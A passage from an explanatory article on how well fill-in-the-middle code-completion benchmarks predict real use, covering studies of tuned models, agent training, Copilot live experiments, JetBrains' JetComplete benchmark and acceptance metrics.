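The researchers did not sort the 32B model's failures, so the cause of its 12-point loss on SAFIM is less clear. The prompt format certainly affects the size of the loss. With every task weighted equally, Zhang and colleagues' category scores for the same tuned model average 50.6% with search-and-replace and 34.2% with a written request, compared with 57.4% with marker tokens. The loss relative to the base model therefore ranges from 12 to 35 points, depending on the format. Some ability may be missing even with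 the best format, but none of the three results shows how much.

Chang and colleagues also tuned 12 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on increasing amounts of public instruction data. Their SAFIM scores ranged from 37.4% to 50.9%, compared with 48.0% for the base model. With more data, the score fell from 50.5% to 37.4%, then recovered to 48.2% with more still. Sampling error is only about 0.4 points with so many tasks, so the tuned models did behave differently. It would be surprising if they lost and then regained the ability to write the missing code; a change in when they stop generating seems more likely.

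The paper also tries to measure surplus text automatically, but some of its figures contradict each other. For the 14B base model, code-like tokens supposedly make up 97% of the average infilling output and 11% of the average failed output. The model failed about a third of the tasks, so the overall average can't be much higher than 70%.

The distinction matters to developers of models, because teaching a model to stop is probably easier than teaching it to program.

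### Does FIM training help coding agents?

Filling in a function and working as a coding agent both require a model to use results computed elsewhere, whether the value a function returns or the output of a command. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, tested whether training a model on the first task helps it with the second.

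They removed whole functions from Python files in 968 GitHub projects, choosing fairly complex ones that a model could still infer from the surrounding code. The models learned to write a short explanation and then the missing function. After this extra stage, the models went through existing training programs for agents. The table shows the share of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified that the agents resolved. The models are small, so only the differences between scores matter.

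| Model | Agent training | Without FIM stage | With FIM stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | R2E-Gym | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SWE-Smith | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | R2E-Gym | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | SWE-Lego | 31.8% | 35.0% |

The score rose every time, but Wang and colleagues measured the gains against their own reproductions of the baselines. R2E-Gym's developers had reported 19.0% for the 7B model without a FIM stage, higher than the 17.8% Wang and colleagues got with one.

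More than half of the 14B model's gain came from 88 tasks where the correct fix changes several functions in one file. It solved 22.7% of these with the FIM stage and 13.6% without it. This fits the idea that the model had learned how functions depend on each other, though the difference is only eight tasks.

Ordinary FIM training might not have the same effect. In a smaller experiment with the 7B model, removing randomly chosen functions raised the average of two SWE-bench scores by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for carefully chosen ones. The main experiments also have no model trained on the same code in its normal order, so some of the gain could come from more training on good Python code.

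The main text gives no scores on FIM benchmarks, either. The study is evidence that one kind of FIM training can help agents, but it doesn't show whether models with higher FIM scores make better agents.

### Do rankings carry over to other coding tasks?

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, looked for transfer in the other direction. They tested seven public models that other teams had trained for SWE-bench on tasks from Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If training on issues had made the models better at programming in general, the improvement should have been especially likely to appear on the Django tasks.

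In the completion task, a model sees the file up to the middle of a function and writes the other half. This is left-to-right completion, because the model doesn't see the code that follows, and the prompts are in chat format. Six of the seven models did worse at it than the models they were built from. The other tests outside SWE-bench involved writing whole functions, repairing errors and solving contest problems. Across all the tests outside SWE-bench, including completion, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10, though many of the changes were small enough to be chance.

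Training on completion didn't transfer well to other tasks either. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct on Django completions raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7%, but its score for writing whole functions rose by only 2 points, and its score for repairing errors fell from 47.4% to 24.5%. The 7B version gained 13 points on completion, but its repair score fell to 1.4%. The researchers say it had overfitted to the output format, so this is another low score that doesn't necessarily mean the model can't write the code.

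The two studies found different effects of agent training on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems. Wang and colleagues found that R2E-Gym training lowered their 14B model's score from 37.2% to 24.1%, and that adding the FIM stage brought it back to 35.2%. Shibaev and colleagues found slight improvements in the public 7B and 32B models trained with R2E-Gym. The large loss that FIM training mostly reversed may therefore be specific to one setup.

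Rankings can also reverse between models that nobody has fine-tuned for one of these tasks. Qwen3 32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct by 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench and by 61.0% to 28.2% on LiveCodeBench, but loses by 43.5% to 60.2% on Django completion. The Django test has 359 functions, so a 17-point difference is far too large to be chance. Shibaev and colleagues still expect benchmarks to separate models that are far apart in overall ability. They warn about comparing models with similar scores, which is usually what someone choosing a model for an editor has to do.

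## Do the scores predict which completions programmers keep?

On the evidence so far, the scores only loosely predict which completions programmers keep. In one live test, small gains on a benchmark accompanied small gains in how much programmers accepted and kept. But Microsoft looked for such a link across 20 live experiments with its Copilot models and found none that it could distinguish from chance. Some changes to the editor also affected programmers' behavior more than a new model did.

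Benchmarks are a form of offline evaluation, which scores a model on stored data. Online evaluation tracks what programmers do with suggestions in a live editor, and it has its own measurement problems.

### Four measures of what programmers keep

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown | How much code each suggestion contained and whether it survived |
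| Retained characters | Characters per user that the programmer accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes | Whether suggestions got better or only longer |
| Dismissals | Suggestions that the programmer explicitly rejected, for example with Escape | Unwanted suggestions that the programmer ignored |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion divided by all characters written | Whether the programmer later deleted the code |

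Acceptance rate is easily inflated by showing shorter suggestions. Suppose an editor shows ten two-line suggestions and the programmer accepts three. If the editor offered the same code one line at a time, each accepted suggestion would count twice, and the programmer would reject the other seven at the first line. The rate would rise from 30% (3 of 10) to 46% (6 of 13), with the same code in the file. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) warns against optimizing for acceptance rate for this reason.

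Counting retained characters favors longer completions. A model that completes the vowel counter with `total = total + 1` scores 17 characters, while one that writes the equivalent `total += 1` scores 10.

JetBrains prefers the ratio of completed code, which is the share of code written using completion. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that this ratio was 1.3 times as high for Python users with the company's multi-word completion as for those with only the standard kind. The ratio and the acceptance rate can rank models differently. *Mellum* compares JetBrains' cloud completion with a much smaller model that runs on the user's own computer. For Go, completion accounted for 46% of the code with the cloud model and 37% with the local one, but programmers accepted 38% of the cloud model's suggestions and 42% of the local model's.

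### What acceptance meant in 2022

The early evidence for acceptance rate comes from GitHub. Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. The survey had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The team averaged the answers into one score for perceived productivity and compared it with dozens of usage measures.

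| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate did best. The team explains that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites part of it. That is plausible, but the two lowest rows are weak evidence that persistence doesn't matter. Their scores are divided by the number of suggestions accepted, so somebody who accepted one perfect suggestion in a month would score 100%. When the team divided by suggestions shown instead, persistence after 30 seconds did almost as well as acceptance.

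Even the best correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the survey scores. The survey also measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how productive they were. A later study, cited by JetBrains researchers, found that experienced developers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster when they were actually about 20% slower.

Acceptance also depends on when people work. Among users in the United States, the acceptance rate was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends. A company that compared last week's model with this week's could easily mistake the effect of a holiday for an improvement in the model. A randomized experiment, often called an A/B test, avoids this problem by giving two groups of users different versions over the same period.

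### Microsoft's offline tests and live experiments

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports both kinds of evidence for the same models. Copilot used to have three models: one for completion at the cursor, one for next-edit suggestions (changes from two lines above the cursor to five below it), and one for edits farther away. Microsoft's team first merged the two editing models and kept the completion model separate. They then trained the merged model to do completion too, so that it could replace both models.

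The team used five offline tests:

| Test | Material | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval with gaps | Solutions with one line, several lines or a random span missing | Unit tests |
| Simulation tests | Replayed editing sessions, including some where certain suggestions would be unwelcome | Human-labeled suggestions, with a language model judging any others |
| Pseudo-online evaluation | Recorded situations in which a programmer had accepted or rejected a suggestion, or there had been none | A language model that knows the outcome |
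| Must-have cases | 19 situations based on earlier failures | A language model, pass or fail |
| Output kinds | Recorded editing situations | Counts of each kind of suggestion and of empty answers |

Only the first is a fill-in-the-middle (FIM) benchmark. On it, the single model had a higher pass@1 than the merged editing model for all three kinds of gap: 93.7% versus 92.0% on single lines, 82.3% versus 75.9% on multiple lines, and 88.0% versus 84.2% on random spans.

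The team then tested the single model on randomly chosen users of Microsoft's VS Code editor. One experiment changed only the model, and another also included four changes to the editor software. The control groups in both experiments used the old pair of models. The table shows relative changes with 95% margins of error.

| Measure, per user | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
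| Suggestions shown | +7.7% ± 6.9 | +4.8% ± 6.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Characters retained after 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |

When only the model changed, programmers kept 13.27% fewer characters after 30 seconds. They accepted about as many suggestions as before, so they kept less code from each accepted suggestion, about 16% less if the estimates are taken at face value. Microsoft's team had already suspected that earlier versions' suggestions were too short or incomplete, and had added training examples to correct this.

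Each experiment reports 12 measures, so some may look significant by chance. A common correction for this lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The drop in retained characters after 30 seconds meets that threshold (p = 0.0005), but the reduction in dismissals with the editor changes does not (p = 0.045).

### Did the benchmark get it wrong?

The offline and online comparisons have different baselines, so together they don't show that real usefulness fell as the benchmark score rose. Offline, the team compared the single model with the merged editing model alone, but online they compared it with that model plus the old completion model. The old completion model was a specialist and may have been better at filling gaps than either of the others. The results would contradict each other only if the old pair had also scored lower than the single model on HumanEval.

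Two separate online experiments against the old pair match the offline comparison more closely. In the first, the team removed the completion model and used the merged editing model for everything. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.5% and retained characters by 19.0%. In the second, run after the extra completion training, accepted suggestions rose by 2.9% but retained characters fell by 13.3%.

The model with the higher HumanEval scores did better on both measures. The 25-point difference in accepted suggestions is larger than its margin of error of about 14 points, but the 6-point difference in retained characters could be chance. The comparison is only rough because the two experiments had different users, ran at different times, and may have used different editor settings. Still, it suggests that training for completion helped in the editor as well as on the benchmark, although not enough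 to match the specialist on retained characters.

The version Microsoft released, with the editor changes, shows no significant loss of retained characters, but the margin of error includes a loss of almost 9%.

Visual Studio Code's blog post *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports significant "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". In the technical report, however, only 25 people answered a survey of about 200 of the most active users in an internal trial. Three noticed an improvement in quality and 22 noticed no difference.

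### What 20 experiments can show

Microsoft's team also checked whether models with higher offline scores did better online. They had complete live experiments for 20 candidate models and analyzed the project's two stages separately. The table shows rank correlations between the multi-line HumanEval score and the change in retained characters.

| | After 30 seconds | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
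| Merging the editing models | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Adding completion | 0.30 | 0.36 |

All four are positive, but none is statistically significant. Each rests on only 8 to 10 experiments, which is too few to say much. For a correlation $r$ from $n$ experiments, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With $r = 0.36$ and $n = 10$, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.35 to 0.81. The benchmark could be a good guide to retained characters, useless, or even slightly misleading. If the true correlation were 0.36, a study would need nearly 60 experiments to have a good chance of detecting it.

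The data probably make any link look weaker than it is, for two reasons. The team ran live experiments only with models that had already done well offline, which excludes the poor models that a benchmark is best at identifying. Each live result also has a wide margin of error, which makes the candidates hard to rank. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a model that scores 40% would do worse with programmers than one that scores 80%. The experiments test the harder task of choosing among good candidates, and the multi-line score wasn't shown to help with that.

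The pseudo-online evaluation looked more promising. In live use, programmers tended to dismiss fewer completions from models with a better ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the two stages. These correlations weren't statistically significant either, after correction for the number of pairs the team examined. Still, it makes sense that a test built from programmers' earlier reactions would predict their later ones better than a test built from short exercises.

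Models that scored higher on the simulation tests tended to show more suggestions, but programmers also tended to dismiss more suggestions from them. The score may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions.

Live experiments also miss problems. In one early round, two candidates met the team's targets offline and online, but team members who used them every day then found that the candidates made suggestions too often, duplicated code, and sometimes inserted the right line in the wrong place. The team wrote the must-have cases in response.

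### How the editor changes the results

Programmers judge a model through an editor, which controls when suggestions are requested and how they are displayed. Microsoft tested several editor settings with the same model. Statistically significant changes are in bold in the table.

| Change to the editor | Accepted | Dismissed | Time until display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ignored suggestions from reappearing | −1.5% | **−22.4%** | **+4.3%** |
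| Wait for the whole answer before showing any of it | **−10.2%** | +1.9% | +1.0% |
| Guess the start of the answer less accurately | **−7.9%** | −4.5% | **+11.4%** |
| Remove a 200-millisecond delay for stored suggestions | −4.7% | +14.4% | **−8.9%** |

The first setting stopped the editor from showing a completion again as a next-edit suggestion after the programmer had ignored it and moved the cursor. This cut dismissals by 22.4%, a larger change than came from replacing the model in either of the earlier experiments, though the setting would not change a HumanEval score.

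The third row is about speed. The editor sends the model a guess at how its answer will begin, and the model can check several guessed tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The older guess worked poorly with the new model, so suggestions took longer to appear and programmers accepted fewer of them. However, removing the 200-millisecond delay saved time without improving acceptance or retention, so the team kept the delay.

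The loss of retained characters was 13.3% without the editor changes and 3.3% with them, but how the changes reduced it is less clear. When the team tested the four changes one at a time, none had a significant effect on retained characters, and their estimated benefits added up to only about 6%. Some of the recovery may be due to chance, since the two figures came from different samples of users.

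### What a gap doesn't test

Except in a few benchmarks such as *Codev-Bench*, every gap has code missing, so a model never has to decide whether to suggest anything. A model that always inserted something would lose no points for doing so on HumanEval. In an editor, this decision comes up constantly. On Microsoft's set of recorded editing situations, the final model returned nothing 47% of the time.

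The scores also don't reflect how long a model takes to respond, which matters because programmers keep typing while they wait. In *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning*, Sagtani, Mehrotra and Liu (2024) put the limit for ordinary completion at half a second. On their benchmark of 375 multi-line gaps from real software projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 23.4% and took 2.85 seconds, while a small DeepSeek-Coder model they had fine-tuned passed 15.5% in 0.85 seconds. Both models are old, but the trade-off between accuracy and speed remains.

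Gap-filling also covers only insertions at one place. Suppose a programmer renames the parameter of the vowel counter:

```
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
```

The useful next step is to replace `word` with `text` two lines down. This change doesn't fill a gap, so a model that can only insert code at the cursor can't make it. Copilot's model can because it outputs line changes. It also receives the programmer's recent edits, which are the best clue here to the next change. FIM benchmarks normally don't include an edit history.

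### A live test that agreed with the benchmark

Sagtani and colleagues provide the best evidence that offline gains can carry over to actual use. They found in usage records from Cody, Sourcegraph's coding assistant, that programmers accepted fewer suggestions at certain places, such as function calls and `if` statements. The team fine-tuned models on more examples of this difficult code, on examples with relevant code from the same project, or on both.

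They then ran a two-week live test with about 350,000 suggestions for each version. The table compares a small DeepSeek-Coder model's scores on CrossCodeEval, a benchmark whose gaps depend on other files, with live results for single-line suggestions. These made up 86% of the total.

| Fine-tuning | CrossCodeEval, Python | CrossCodeEval, Java | Live: acceptance rate | Live: persistence after 30 seconds |
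|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Difficult code | 31.8% | 37.1% | +2.57% | +1.64% |
| Project context | 32.3% | 37.4% | +3.24% | +1.94% |
| Both | 33.3% | 37.8% | +3.97% | +2.15% |

The three fine-tuned versions ranked in the same order offline and online, and every live gain in the table was significant. Three versions would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so the matching order alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that all three versions improved both offline and online. The paper gives slightly different sizes for the offline and online models, so they may not be identical.

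Conditions at Sourcegraph favored a match between benchmark scores and what programmers kept. The versions differed only in their training, and none was slower than the original. The benchmark also tested the use of code from other files, which the product needed. Microsoft, by contrast, was replacing two models with one that behaved differently in the editor. But even at Sourcegraph, no version had a significant gain in persistence after five minutes for suggestions of more than five lines.

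### Deciding when to show a completion

At JetBrains, only 31% of generated completions reach the screen, and programmers accept 31% of those, so about nine in ten generated completions are never accepted. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) used two small classifiers to try to avoid requesting or showing completions that programmers wouldn't accept. A trigger uses signals such as typing speed to determine whether to request a completion, and a filter uses the finished completion to determine whether to show it.

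| Live result | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Ratio of completed code | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% | −2.4% |

The filter raised acceptance by a third to a half without changing the completion model, so a FIM benchmark would have shown no difference. The filter may also have reduced the amount of completed code, although the drops were not statistically significant in these groups of 62 to 151 users. Someone who looked only at acceptance would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the filter from someone who looked only at completed code.

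Offline tests on recorded completions had predicted this pattern of higher acceptance and fewer inserted characters, but they predicted the amounts less accurately. The team set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that blocking one completion changes what the programmer does next, which creates new opportunities for completion. A recorded dataset can't reproduce this effect because the programmer's actions in it are fixed.

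### JetBrains builds its own benchmark

Offline tests can also be more useful if they resemble the product. JetBrains built a private benchmark, JetComplete, for Mellum. It removes code where programmers would plausibly need completions, including in the middle of a line or token, and adds code from other files using the same methods as the live product.

Its main measure, the KK score, is modeled on someone reading a suggestion from the top. It counts the lines that closely match any line of the reference completion, stops at the first line that doesn't, and divides the count by the number of lines in the suggestion. If a model writes the three correct lines of the vowel counter's loop and then three lines that don't belong, the suggestion scores 0.5.

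The team checked this against people's ratings of how useful completions were. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For multi-line completions, kappa was 0.61 for the KK score, 0.50 for a language model acting as judge and 0.28 for exact match. For single-line completions, the values were much closer, at 0.57, 0.57 and 0.49 respectively.

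JetComplete ranks models very differently from the public benchmarks:

| Model | SAFIM (pass@1) | HumanEval-Infilling (pass@1) | JetComplete (KK score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder 8B | 60.8% | 71.3% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 5.7B | 59.7% | 75.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.8% | 63.7% | 0.19 |
| Mellum 4B, base | 49.6% | 45.8% | 0.48 |
| Mellum 4B, fine-tuned | 52.9% | 55.9% | 0.63 |
| Mellum 4B, after preference training | 52.2% | 53.8% | 0.69 |

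Qwen2.5-Coder probably scores low because it keeps writing after it has filled the gap. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, made Mellum slightly worse on both public benchmarks but better on JetComplete, so a team that followed the public scores would have rejected that version.

JetComplete gives Mellum an advantage over the other models, because JetBrains used the same tool to cut gaps for the benchmark and for Mellum's fine-tuning. The KK score can also favor short suggestions, since one correct line gets full marks even if ten are missing. This effect explains at most part of the gain from preference training, because exact matches also rose, from 30.4% to 42.7%.

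The live results don't show whether JetComplete predicts what programmers keep. The cloud model's completions make up a larger share of the code than the local model's in all nine language groups, for example 39% against 25% in Python. But the local model is about 40 times smaller, so almost any sensible benchmark would have ranked the cloud model higher. The paper says that choosing a model by public leaderboards alone often fails in production, but it reports no live test of models that the benchmarks rank differently.

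### Asking programmers to choose

*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected votes on ten models from programmers using a coding assistant. The ranking, based on more than 11,604 votes, differed from those of fixed benchmarks and chat comparisons. The paper attributes this to differences between the benchmark tasks and the code people were working on. The votes record which suggestion a programmer preferred, but not whether the code was still there later.

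Programmers also want different things. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some Copilot users asked for fewer suggestions and others wanted it to do more. Microsoft therefore trained one model with three settings. The low setting makes fewer and smaller suggestions, while the high setting makes suggestions more often and may write larger pieces of code. For the same unfinished Python class, the low setting offered five small steps and left the programmer to choose the methods, while the high setting offered three larger steps and added error handling that the programmer hadn't yet requested.
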